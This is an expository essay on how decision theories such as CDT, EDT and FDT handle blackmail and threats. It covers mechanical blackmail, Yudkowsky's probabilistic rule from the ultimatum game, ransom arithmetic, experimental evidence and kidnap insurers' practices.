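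This works even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. With a prize of 1,000, being a payer costs 50 on average, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of getting the prize on tails by more than ten percentage points.

Dai revised the rule in February 2010 so that the agent chooses a complete policy, meaning a response to every possible observation, instead of one response at a time. As McAllister (2011) explains in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent calculates the expected utility of every possible policy without considering what it has observed, and picks the best one. It then looks up that policy's response to its actual observation.

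An updateless agent still uses evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an agent estimates the chance that the next ball drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls will be red. Under the best policy, its estimate is one half at first and four ninths after a red ball is drawn, the same as with ordinary learning. Updateless choice differs from ordinary choice only if the agent's response to one observation affects what happens in cases where it observes something else.

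### Mechanical blackmail

Threats can have this feature, because how a target would respond to a threat may affect whether anyone threatens her. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) illustrates this with a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and the target. He has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless she wires him $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, he cannot stop it. He predicts her perfectly and starts the program only if he foresees that she will pay. She has just received the program's letter and must decide whether to pay.

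Under CDT she should pay, because the program is already running and $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows that she reasons this way, so he runs no risk by starting the program. She would also pay under EDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares instead propose functional decision theory (FDT), the view that an agent should choose as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever it runs or somebody predicts it. Suppose the blackmailer predicts perfectly. If an FDT agent's procedure responds to the letter by paying, he will have foreseen this, so she gets the letter and loses $1,000. If it responds by refusing, he will have foreseen that, so she gets no letter and loses nothing. She would therefore refuse.

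Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between the target's decision and the blackmailer's prediction subjunctive dependence. Two calculators will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. If the sum had a different answer, both displays would be different. If both calculators happen to be pink, however, that is only a correlation, and painting one would not change the other. The blackmailer's model of the target is like the second calculator's display, not its color.

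The distinction matters for a related scam. A predictor hears a rumour that a woman's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000, and finds out whether it is true. He writes to her only if the house is clean and she will respond to the letter by paying $1,000, or if it has termites and she will not pay. An EDT agent pays, because paying would be evidence that the house is clean. CDT and FDT agents both refuse, because paying does not affect whether the house has termites. The letter is not a threat in the sense used here, since its author does not plan to harm anyone.

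### When the blackmailer makes mistakes

Let *e* be the chance that the blackmailer misjudges his target, so that he threatens refusers with probability *e* and payers with probability 1 − *e*. A policy of refusing then costs *e* × *h* on average, and a policy of paying costs (1 − *e*) × *d*. Refusing is better if

*e* < *d*/(*d* + *h*).

In mechanical blackmail this is 1,000/1,001,000, or just under 0.1 percent.

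| Chance of a mistake | Average cost of refusing | Average cost of paying | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.09% | $900 | $999 | Refuse |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $999 | Pay |
| 1% | $10,000 | $990 | Pay |
| 50% | $500,000 | $500 | Pay |

Yudkowsky and Soares use a slightly simpler version in which payers always get the letter. With a 0.09 percent chance of a mistake, their FDT agent refuses even after receiving the letter, when she knows that the blackmailer misjudged her and that she is about to lose $1,000,000. They also say she would pay at an error rate of 0.011 percent, but this must be a misprint for 0.11 percent, because 0.011 percent of $1,000,000 is only $110.

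FDT therefore sometimes recommends paying. In mechanical blackmail, if the blackmailer judges 99 people out of 100 correctly, an FDT agent pays the $1,000, just as a CDT agent would. Refusal is the better policy only if he threatens payers more than *h*/*d* times as often as refusers. That ratio is 1,000 in mechanical blackmail, so he would have to be right about 999 times in 1,000, which is hard to believe of any human judge of character. In the running example the ratio is only 5, so he would have to be right more than five times out of six, which somebody who knows a family well might manage.

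A threatener who makes mistakes can also ask for less. If he errs 1 percent of the time and threatens a harm of 500, an FDT target will pay any demand up to about 5. But making the threat costs him 10, so he would lose money. At that cost, he has to err about 2 percent of the time before any demand she will pay earns him a profit. Updateless refusal therefore gives the least protection against threats that cost almost nothing to make and would do enormous harm.

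One target's refusal may not stop the threatener either. In the running example, he breaks even if a quarter of the people he threatens pay, assuming that he punishes everyone who refuses. If he threatens only people he expects to pay and misjudges one person in six, he still breaks even when only one person in sixteen is a payer. He then threatens three refusers by mistake for every payer, and each of those refusers loses 500.

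### The argument in three premises

The case for refusing after the letter has arrived can be put as follows:

1. Whether the threatener makes a threat depends on what he predicts the target would do about it.
2. The target should therefore evaluate her policy, by how well it does across all the situations she might have been in, with or without a threat.
3. She can follow the best policy even after the threat has arrived.

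Critics have objections to each of these premises.

### Threateners who do not predict

Some threateners know nothing about their targets. A criminal who sends the same demand to a million addresses threatens payers and refusers equally often (the last row of the table). Unless later threateners will hear of the refusal, an updateless target deters no one by refusing him, and should pay if the threat is real and the harm exceeds the demand. Defenders of updateless refusal can accept this, since their theory never required refusing such a threat. But this gives threateners a reason to avoid learning about their targets, which a later section discusses.

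Other threateners rely on rough statistics. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) raised this difficulty for Newcomb's problem, the standard case in this debate. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if he expects you to take that box and leave another containing $1,000. According to *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), you must take only the closed box if you grant that his prediction and your choice depend on the same procedure. MacAskill objects that most ways of predicting your choice do not involve your procedure at all. For example, the predictor may know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. On the most natural reading of functional decision theory (FDT), this is a mere correlation, so you should take both boxes.

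The same goes for a kidnapper who picks hostages by passport because some countries' citizens usually pay. A family does not decide whether to refuse by the same procedure that produced those past payments, so FDT gives it no more reason to refuse than CDT does. The decision theorist Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT's defenders could accept such results. MacAskill replied that the theory would then lose much of its appeal, because the intuition for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made his prediction.

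*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) develops this objection with two predictors whose predictions always agree, though one simulates people and the other looks for a gene. If both were blackmailers, they would send letters to the same people, yet an FDT agent would refuse the one who simulates and pay the one who looks for the gene. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an agent can break a merely statistical correlation by acting differently. That is plausible when the correlation is imperfect, but hard to reconcile with the stipulation that the two methods never disagree.

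It is also unclear when two systems run the same procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. Whether it computes the same sums as ours depends on what the minus sign means in that country, and he doubts there is any deeper fact about the matter. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that if an agent's procedure in fact leads her to pay, then supposing that it outputs a refusal means supposing a mathematical falsehood, from which anything follows. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfying account of such suppositions and call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They consider it a technical problem, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false.

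Demski answers that FDT was meant as an umbrella term, and that Dai's theory is clear enough for problems with a single agent and known probabilities. The table above needed only the error rates and no impossible suppositions. But someone still has to decide whether a given threatener's error rates would change with the target's policy, and the problem with the calculators arises in that decision.

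### The target who already has the letter

Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his objections. He asks you to imagine a blackmailer who could ruin you by revealing an indiscretion, but will keep it secret for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and you are certain you will never face such a situation again. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. Defenders of refusal reply that a person who refuses would probably not have received the demand, but Schwarz considers this irrelevant because you can no longer avoid the demand.

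The error calculation narrows this disagreement. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent will refuse to pay $1 only if the blackmailer misjudges fewer than about one person in a million. She pays a less accurate blackmailer, as Schwarz recommends.

MacAskill's example, Bomb, assumes that kind of accuracy. You must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left is free but contains a bomb, and you will burn to death if you take it. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb there because she predicted you would take Right, and she makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice cannot affect anyone else. An FDT agent takes Left. MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you know for certain what each option will bring, you should take the one that is best for you.

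Bomb has the same structure as mechanical blackmail, except that nobody profits from it. Taking Right corresponds to paying and taking Left to refusing, and the predictor plants the bomb only for people she expects to pay. By the formula above, an FDT agent takes Left unless burning to death is worse for her than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Anyone who finds this absurd has reason to doubt refusing in mechanical blackmail too, because the two cases differ only in the numbers.

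A commenter on MacAskill's critique noticed that it does not specify what the predictor's simulation of you sees. If the simulation sees an empty Left box, it will take Left. The bomb in front of you then shows that the predictor made a mistake, and an updateless agent will take Right. The dispute arises only if the predictor tested how you respond to a visible bomb. Likewise, a policy of refusing demands helps a target only if the threatener predicts how the target will respond to the demand itself.

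Demski defends taking Left by arguing that a description of a decision problem is incomplete unless it includes how agents come to face the problem. MacAskill's own description mentions the predictor's error rate, so Demski thinks it is fair to count all the cases in which she planted no bomb. MacAskill responded with an example in which you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches, but have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. He argued that if you should act on your earlier beliefs, you should order avocado, which is clearly wrong. Demski replied that, by your earlier beliefs, the best policy was to order whichever you turned out to prefer. This seems right, and it answers the sandwich objection, but not the objection from Bomb, where following the policy that looked best beforehand kills you.

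Some defenders add that you might be the predictor's simulation, in which case your choice would still determine whether she plants the bomb. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* replies that one can stipulate that simulations are not conscious, and that a selfish simulation would have no reason to care what happens to the real person.

These examples reflect a disagreement about how to measure success. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT agents end up better off in all "fair" problems, those where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma at hand, though they admit they cannot yet define fairness precisely. A commenter on Schwarz's post pointed out that the situations in which a CDT agent does better are also rarer. Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average. He prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of problems, however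 the agent came to face them, and admits he cannot prove his test superior.

He also gives a case in which he thinks FDT agents do worse by any measure. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT told people not to have children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So as an FDT agent he has children, and his life is worse than a CDT agent's would be. This is a real drawback of evaluating what the theory tells everyone to do instead of only one's own policy. It does not show that a target should pay, since the blackmailer in the original case is predicting her and not her father.

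The critics are right that once a target has received a threatening letter, paying leaves her better off. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and they accept that an FDT agent may do badly in the situation she is actually in. They would say that this loss is worth accepting because the policy usually prevents such letters.

### Following the policy under threat

Even if refusing is the best policy, it deters a predictor only if the target would actually refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an FDT agent has no wish to abandon FDT when the letter arrives, because she expects that she would have received more letters if she followed a procedure that led her to give in at this point. This may hold for an ideal agent, but a human target who accepts the argument may still panic and pay. A good predictor will take this into account and would then threaten her despite her belief in FDT.

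CDT agents have another way to become refusers. One who foresees mechanical blackmail would pay for a device that binds her to refuse, because the blackmailer would then leave her alone. Schwarz suggests changing her desires instead. If she is so proud that she would rather be ruined than submit, CDT recommends refusing. Her pride works like a fine for submitting that nobody can cancel. However, it also makes her refuse a criminal who sends his demand to everybody, so she suffers the harm without having deterred him, whereas an FDT agent would pay.

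Yudkowsky and Soares object that binding oneself takes foresight and resources, while an FDT agent simply acts as she would have bound herself to act. Binding can also come too late. Suppose a blackmailer copies a computer program in March to find out how it will respond to a letter in May. In April the program gets a chance to rewrite itself. If it follows CDT, it will bind itself to refuse anyone who examines it from then on. But nothing it does in April can affect a copy made in March, so it makes an exception for this blackmailer. He has already watched the copy reason its way to the same exception, so he sends the letter. An FDT program would refuse him too, and he would have foreseen that from the copy.

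Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice if it implies that its followers should stop using it for future problems. They report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept this implication and hold that a rational agent's choices can be inconsistent over time.

### A theory of choice or of commitment

MacAskill suspects that the two sides are answering different questions. He distinguishes a standard for judging acts from a procedure for making decisions. In chess, checkmate decides who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly and needs rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. CDT is a standard for acts, while most arguments for FDT concern which decision procedure is best to have. MacAskill proposes judging acts, rules and characters separately by their effects, a view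 he calls Global CDT. On this view, paying the blackmailer can be the right act even though the right kind of person to be is one who refuses.

Much of the disagreement is then about the word "rational". Both sides would advise a target to become a refuser before any threat arrives, and both would build a machine that refuses, if the threatener predicts well enough. They still disagree about someone who has never thought about extortion and has just received her first blackmail letter. Under Global CDT, she should pay this blackmailer and become a refuser afterwards, because becoming one can influence only later threateners. Under FDT, she should refuse him too if he predicts well enough, because foreseeing that she would pay once and then reform would have given him good reason to threaten her before anyone else did.

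## Paying with a probability too low to reward the threat

A target who always refuses loses 500 whenever a threatener misjudges her or has never heard of her policy. She could lose less on average by sometimes paying. If she pays rarely enough, a threatener who knows the odds still expects to lose money by threatening her, so in the strict sense she is not giving in.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the paper on functional decision theory, included a rule of this kind in his online novel *planecrash*, where older children teach younger ones to use it when dividing sweets. Some readers have since extended it to threats.

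### Dividing ten dollars

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split $10 with a responder, and both get nothing if she rejects the split. They play only once. A responder who follows CDT accepts $1, because $1 is better than nothing, and a proposer who knows this offers her no more.

Suppose she thinks $5 each is fair (a later section discusses where such a figure might come from). She could reject anything less, and a proposer who knows this can do no better than offer $5. But he may honestly believe that $4 for her is fair, perhaps because he did more of the work, and if he offers that, neither of them gets anything. Yudkowsky (2016) points out in *Ultimatum Game* that if this were the rational policy, two people whose ideas of fairness differed by a cent would lose the whole $10.

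His rule is to accept an unfair offer just rarely enough that the proposer expects less from it than from an equal split. If the proposer offers $4, he keeps $6, so the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, or 83 percent. He can then expect slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, the amount he could have had for certain by offering an equal split. If he offers $1, he keeps $9, so she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9, or 56 percent.

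The responder's chance of accepting should fall further below these fractions as the offers get worse, so that the proposer loses a little more with every extra dollar he tries to take. Yudkowsky suggests raising the fraction to the power of 1.01. The proposer then expects about $4.99 if he offers $4 and $4.97 if he offers $1. *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes the novel's lesson that these rejections are not retaliation. The low offer could be an honest mistake, so the responder rejects it only often enough to make it unprofitable.

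One reader suggested a neater rule, in which the responder accepts with a probability equal to the share offered. The proposer again does best by offering half. The table compares what the responder can expect under the three rules.

| Offer | Reject everything below $5 | Accept with probability equal to the share | Accept just rarely enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5.00 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| $4 | $0 | $1.60 | $3.33 |
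| $3 | $0 | $0.90 | $2.14 |
| $2 | $0 | $0.40 | $1.25 |
| $1 | $0 | $0.10 | $0.56 |

The neater rule's obvious flaw is that it rejects half of all fair offers. Yudkowsky's rule accepts each offer about as often as it can without making low offers profitable.

If the proposer knows the responder's rule and only wants money, always rejecting low offers works as well as Yudkowsky's rule, since he offers $5 either way. Yudkowsky's rule is better only when a low offer comes anyway. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* made this objection and added that the rule may encourage low offers from optimists, who would rather gamble on her accepting than meet her terms. Another asked why she shouldn't seek more than half by announcing that she will accept with a probability equal to the square of her share. A third calculated that the proposer would then do best to offer two thirds of the money,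 which she would accept only four times in nine, so she could expect $2.96 instead of $5.

Some waste may be unavoidable, because Stuart Armstrong proved that no method of bargaining can both avoid all waste and give people no reason to misstate what they want. Yudkowsky proposed his rule in response to that proof. He presents the rule as an informal suggestion and says that nobody has derived a solution of this kind from a formal decision theory.

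The responder may also be making a threat. Rejecting $4 costs her $4, and she plans to do it only because of its effect on the proposer. By the cost test that is a threat, so a proposer who never yields to threats should ignore it and offer her $1. A reasonable reply is that she is using the threat only to get her fair share, but then applying the rule requires a notion of fairness from outside the payoffs to determine which party is being unreasonable.

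### Chicken

The same procedure works in other games. The player facing a demand first works out what the other player would get from a fair outcome, then gives in with a probability just low enough that the other player can expect less than that from making the demand.

Two drivers are heading towards each other. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses 100. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. A fair solution is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 2 on average to each driver.

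Now one driver announces that he will keep going whatever happens. If the other swerves with probability *p*, he can expect

5*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 105*p* − 100.

This is less than 2 if *p* is below 102/105, or about 97 percent. So she swerves almost every time, and they crash about once in 35 encounters. Her average loss is 3.8, compared with 100 if she never swerved. She would lose only 1 by always swerving, but then any driver could gain 5 from her by making the same announcement.

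### The ransom version

In the running example, the threatener ends up with *d* − *c* = 90 if the target pays, and with −(*c* + *k*) = −30 if she refuses and he carries out the threat. If she pays with probability *p*, he can expect

*p*(*d* − *c*) − (1 − *p*)(*c* + *k*) = *p*(*d* + *k*) − (*c* + *k*).

Threatening her therefore loses money if

*p* < (*c* + *k*)/(*d* + *k*).

With the usual numbers this is 30/120, or 25 percent, the break-even payment probability that earlier sections used for governments and hostage-takers. If a target pays 24 percent of the time, the threatener loses 1.2 on average. If he threatens her anyway, her expected loss is 0.24 × 100 + 0.76 × 500 = 404, compared with 500 if she always refused.

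That is a modest saving. Someone following the rule gives in 97 percent of the time in Chicken and 83 percent of the time to an offer of $4, but less than a quarter of the time to a ransom demand. In all three cases, the limit on the probability of giving in is the other party's gain from a fair outcome divided by his gain from having his demand met, with both gains measured from what he gets after a refusal.

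| Case | His demand is met | She refuses | Fair outcome for him | Limit on giving in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game, offer of $4 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 5/6 = 83% |
| Chicken | 5 | −100 | 2 | 102/105 = 97% |
| Ransom | 90 | −30 | 0 | 30/120 = 25% |

When two parties divide a surplus, each is entitled to part of it. A proposer who keeps $6 takes only $1 more than his share, so an occasional rejection is enough to cancel his gain. An extortionist is entitled to nothing, so all of his profit is excess. The target can sometimes pay him without rewarding the threat only because threatening costs him something. The limit on how often to give in is highest in Chicken, because a crash hurts the driver who caused it as much as his victim, so even a small chance of one deters him.

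The limit therefore depends heavily on the threatener's costs. The table changes one or two of the four numbers at a time and gives the target's expected loss if she pays as often as the limit allows.

| Change to the example | Limit on paying | Expected loss once threatened | Loss from always refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 400 | 500 |
| Harm rises to 5,000 | 25% | 3,775 | 5,000 |
| Demand falls to 50 | 43% | 307 | 500 |
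| Carrying out the threat costs him 500 | 85% | 160 | 500 |
| Carrying it out costs him nothing | 10% | 460 | 500 |
| Carrying it out and making it both cost him nothing | 0% | 500 | 500 |

The harm *h* does not appear in the formula, so a target who follows this rule pays no more often when the threatened harm is greater. A greater harm lowers the critical risk of a target who decides case by case, but under this rule the threatener gains nothing by threatening something worse. The drawback is that the target still suffers the harm three times in four, even when it is terrible.

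A threatener is more likely to be paid if he asks for less. If he spent 10 on the threat and asks for no more than that, the target can pay every time without rewarding him.

If the threatener bears no further cost after a refusal, the limit falls to *c*/*d*, here 10 percent. This happens if inflicting the harm costs him nothing or if he will drop the threat. A target who was sure he would drop the threat would not pay at all. If she thinks there is an even chance that he will carry it out, his expected cost after a refusal is 10 instead of 20, and the limit is 20/110, or 18 percent.

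If threats also cost nothing to make, the highest probability of payment that doesn't reward them is zero. Someone who can send one more demand for free and do the harm by pressing a key gains from any chance of payment, so the rule amounts to never paying. It therefore helps least with cheap, destructive threats, which are also where a policy of refusal is weakest.

### What the rule takes for granted

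The target has to know what threatening costs the threatener. Suppose she estimates *c* and *k* at 10 and 20 when they are really 2 and 3. The true limit is then 5/103, or about 5 percent, and paying 24 percent of the time would give him an average profit of almost 20. He has good reason to mislead her, since she pays more often if she believes his costs are high. Supporters of the rule advise a target who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs to refuse, and one who knows a little to pay with a probability she is confident is too low to reward him. That probability will often be close to zero.

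Threateners also differ. Suppose a hundred consider threatening her. Ten have never heard of her policy and will come regardless, and a few have the low costs of 2 and 3. If she never pays, only the first ten come, and she loses 5,000. If she pays 24 percent of the time, the low-cost threateners come as well, and she loses 404 on average to each arrival. With two low-cost threateners she loses 4,848 in total, slightly less than if she never paid, but with three she loses 5,252, which is more than if she never paid.

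The threatener must also be able to tell the target apart from others with softer policies. Yudkowsky discusses this for the ultimatum game. If a responder accepts $3 with a probability of 70 percent, the proposer expects $4.90 and should not offer it. But suppose some responders are "doves" who accept $3 nine times in ten, which gives him an expected $6.30. If he cannot recognise them and they make up more than one responder in fourteen, he should offer everybody $3. The ransom version is more fragile. If all other targets pay 24 percent of the time, one in 76 who always pays is enough to make threatening a random target profitable. A careful target in such a population would have to pay less often than the formula permits, to make up for the others.

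A small expected loss may not deter a threatener, even if he knows all this. At 24 percent he has roughly one chance in four of making 90 and three in four of losing 30, and many people accept gambles like that in casinos. Lowering the probability to 10 percent raises his expected loss from 1.2 to 18, but it also raises hers by another 56 whenever he threatens her anyway.

Some evidence on how people respond to known odds of refusal comes from *On the Stochasticity of Ultimatum Games* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2022). Students at Chinese universities played the proposer 200 times against a computer, each time offering it 50, 100, 150 or 200 points out of 200. The computer accepted these offers with fixed probabilities of 44, 55, 70 and 100 percent, so the lowest offer earned the proposer the most on average, 66 points against 55 for the next lowest. Of the 634 students, 425 saw these probabilities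 on the screen each time they chose. They still offered an average of 74.4 points, while the others, who had to learn the odds from experience, offered 90.8.

The students who saw the odds did move towards the profitable offer, but their offers changed little further for most of the 200 rounds. The more strongly risk-averse students offered more, as did those who failed a simple probability test. If threateners made the same mistakes, the rule would deter them more than the arithmetic implies. But these students were choosing how generous to be to a machine, with small sums at stake, and kidnappers are presumably less cautious.

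Qi and colleagues could guarantee that their computer kept to its probabilities, but a target who announces a probability of 24 percent has to convince the threatener that she will leave the decision to chance. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an attempt to do this at work. Before the annual review, an employee who ran the risk analytics team of a financial technology company told the boss that the probability of staying rather than resigning would depend on the outcome. It would be 100 percent after the highest rating, 90 percent after an average one, 70 percent after a below-average one and 50 percent if the employee was put on a performance improvement plan. The rating was average, and the employee rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, which meant staying.

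The boss never saw the die. The employee had offered to commit in advance to a number that would determine the outcome and could be checked afterwards, but nobody thought this necessary. An unseen roll is weak evidence, because an employee who wanted to stay could have said 6 whatever came up. A commenter warned that in most workplaces such a scheme would cause a lasting loss of trust, and said it worked here because the people involved dealt with risk for a living.

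In Kreps and Wilson's model, an ordinary target near the end of the series expects to lose the same amount whether she pays or refuses, so she has no reason to ignore the die. The target of a real threat does have a reason, because she can still save 400 by paying when the die comes up "refuse". The rule therefore needs a binding device, or a target who follows policies as FDT recommends, just as much as flat refusal does.

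The policy also requires the target to roll only once for each threat. If the threatener doesn't carry out the threat after a refusal but repeats his demand each day, a target who rolls again each time with a 24 percent chance of paying has an 85 percent chance of paying within a week.

All this becomes much harder to accept when lives are at stake. If a government ransomed hostages by this rule and kidnappers killed the rest, then 76 out of every 100 hostages would die, and each family would know that a random number had decided against them. Officials would probably find that harder to defend than either a refusal on principle or a ransom. Some of the rule's supporters suggest that a party can instead just be hard to predict, as nuclear powers are about how they would answer a conventional attack. This avoids the public lottery but gives up control over the probability. The kidnapper has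 to guess, and the guess deters him only if it is below 25 percent. He knows that most families badly want to pay, so it may well be higher. (The next section discusses ways for a target to pay for certain and impose costs on the threatener instead.)

### How people respond to low offers

Nobody has run an experiment in which targets roll dice to decide whether to pay a ransom, but economists have run the ultimatum game many times since 1982. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40.4 percent of the money on average, and responders rejected 16.2 percent of offers.

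These two averages fit Yudkowsky's rule closely. A proposer who keeps 59.6 percent of the money, and gets it 83.8 percent of the time, can expect 49.9 percent, almost the same as from an equal split. Under the rule, a responder would reject an offer of 40.4 percent slightly more than 16.1 percent of the time. Part of this match must be luck, because multiplying the averages doesn't account for how the rejections were spread over good and bad offers.

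Yudkowsky quotes the acceptance rate for each offer in a single published experiment on splitting $10. He also gives separate rates, apparently read off a graph, for people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems whose obvious answers are wrong. Multiplying each rate by the amount the proposer keeps gives the proposer's expected payoff from that offer.

| Offer | All responders accept | Proposer expects | High scorers accept | Proposer expects | Limit under the rule |
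|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 99% | $4.95 | 100% |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 92% | $5.52 | 83% |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 51% | $3.57 | 71% |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 33% | $2.64 | 63% |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 26% | $2.34 | 56% |

Proposers earned 6 cents less on average by offering $4 instead of $5, and $1.65 less by offering $3. But $4 was the most profitable offer to make to high scorers, who accepted it more often than the rule allows. Both groups rejected offers of $3 or less much more often than they needed to in order to make them unprofitable. Yudkowsky suggests that this may be sensible where proposers also meet doves, for the reason given above. A simpler explanation is that people resent a bad offer and enjoy turning it down.

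Responders seem to react to the proposer's choice as well as to the sum. They are far more likely to accept $2 if they know the experimenter has forbidden the proposer to offer more. This is expected if rejections serve to influence proposers, since a rejection can't influence proposers who had no better offer to make.

*The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* (Cooper and Dutcher, 2011) pooled data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly against strangers. With experience, responders became more likely to reject low offers and to accept high ones, so rejections are not a beginner's mistake. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) tested another version of the idea that rejections are errors by comparing several evolutionary models with the experimental record. In models where rejecting never benefits anyone and survives only because it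 is a mistake that does little harm, the most common minimum demand should be zero, and higher ones should be steadily rarer. Experiments do not show this pattern. Rejecting can be an advantage in a different model, where proposers have some way of finding out the lowest offer a particular responder will accept. A target's policy deters threats under the same condition, that the people making them can find out what it is.

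The effect varies from place to place. Oosterbeek and colleagues mention average offers of 26 percent in an experiment in Peru and 51 percent in one in Japan. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30 percent. At that rate, a proposer who tried to keep 70 percent could expect little more than 35 percent on average.

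These experiments show that many people will give up money to refuse an unfair division, often enough to make proposing one unprofitable. They are less informative about ransom, because Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders reject less often when there is more money to divide, and a responder who turns down $3 loses only $3. In the running example, a target who must refuse because of her die roll has to give up 400 and then watch the threatener do the harm.

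## Paying while leaving the threatener worse off

A target can pay the threatener every time, rather than roll a die to decide whether to pay, and still reduce what he gains from the threat. A participant in an online discussion of blackmail defended one rule for doing this, which is to make sure that a threat always leaves the threatener worse off than if he hadn't made it.

The target roughly estimates what the threatener could gain, then acts to bring that gain down to zero or below. She might offer him very little, tell his acquaintances about the blackmail, or start a legal battle in which she is willing to lose money as long as he ends up with a net loss. She explains this policy to anyone who asks.

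### Two ways to follow the rule

In the running example, the target can settle for less than the 10 the threat cost to make, say 5. Or she can pay the full 100 and then impose more than 90 in costs on the threatener, say 95. Suppose imposing them costs her 50.

| Response | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 100 | +90 | −100 |
| Pays 5 | −5 | −5 |
| Pays 100, then imposes costs of 95 | −5 | −150 |
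| Refuses, and he drops the threat | −10 | 0 |
| Refuses, and he carries it out | −30 | −500 |

He has reason to accept 5 because he cannot recover the 10 he spent making the threat. Any deal that leaves him between −30 and 0 is better for him than carrying out the threat and worse than never having made it. If he would otherwise drop the threat, the deal has to leave him between −10 and 0, a range only as wide as the cost of making the threat. He may still hold out for 100 if he thinks she will give in. Like the extortionist with twenty victims, he may also punish her for the low offer to impress his other targets.

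The second way also has an upper limit. If the threatener foresees that the target will pay and then impose costs of 130 on him, he expects to end up at −40 and would rather carry out the threat. This partly answers a critic who asked why the target should care what the threatener has spent, instead of hitting back as hard as she can.

A plan to pay and then hurt him is also harder to make credible. Once she has paid and is safe, spending another 50 to hurt him gains her nothing in this encounter, so that part of the plan is itself a threat by the cost test. He has less reason to doubt it if she can get her money back by pursuing him, or if the police will pursue him for their own reasons.

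Under either method, the threatener still does better than if the target had refused, so expecting a refusal would deter him at least as well. As with paying at random, the advantage over refusing comes when someone threatens the target anyway.

### Objections to the rule

Critics doubted that anyone could follow the rule, because a target rarely knows what the threatener has spent. The reply was that she should use a conservative estimate, so if his costs could be anything from 4 to 15, she should offer less than 4. That would leave him worse off, but the less she knows, the lower her offer has to be, and he may treat a very low offer as a refusal. Estimating is even harder if she attacks his reputation, since she then has to put a value on the damage.

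Another difficulty is that a threatener may find a lawyer who works for a share of the proceeds. Suppose a blackmailer spends $1,500,000 on lawyers and collects $1,000,000, so he loses $500,000, as the rule requires. A second man hears that this target pays, and finds a lawyer who will take half of whatever they extract and nothing if they fail. He also collects $1,000,000, and keeps $500,000 after risking almost nothing. One reply is that a lawyer who knowingly helped with blackmail would be committing a crime, so the problem mainly concerns weak lawsuits. The target can also apply the rule to the client and lawyer's combined gains and costs. A lawyer who does 10 worth of work for half of a payment of 5 loses 7.5, and has good reason to turn down the next such client.

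The critics also objected that a threatener's costs do not stay the same, because once people know that a target pays, they look for cheaper ways to threaten her, such as finding a better lawyer. The defender replied that the policy can adjust. If the next threatener spends only 2, she offers him less than 2. As the cost of threats approaches zero, so do her payments, and the policy becomes one of refusal, as paying at random also does. The reply works in principle, but she has to notice whenever threats become cheaper, and threateners have good reason to hide it.

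Even if she calculates correctly, onlookers may see only that she paid. A critic predicted that they would conclude "he pays out sometimes" and keep making threats. Explaining the policy to anyone who asks deters only those who ask and believe the answer. A threatener who expects either a refusal or a payment of 100 without retaliation will still try if he thinks the chance of payment is above 25 percent, the break-even point.

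The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a cost. Suppose a man has an honest claim against the target that would have brought him 60. He also spends 10 on a threat, which sours the negotiations, and he receives 50 in total. If only his spending counts as a cost, he is 40 ahead. But he would have had 60 without the threat, so it left him 20 worse off. The second measure is the right one for judging whether he will make another threat. But other people may have no honest claim to lose, and they learn from his case that someone spent 10 and received 50. To deter them, the target should count only the spending that they would also have to bear.

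### How insurers keep ransoms low

Kidnap insurers nearly follow the rule. *Held to ransom* (2019), the political economist Anja Shortland's summary of her book *Kidnap*, explains that they aim for a final ransom that leaves the kidnappers no economic profit. Economic profit is what remains after subtracting all costs, including what the kidnappers could have earned by doing something else. The rule is stricter because it requires the kidnappers to make a loss.

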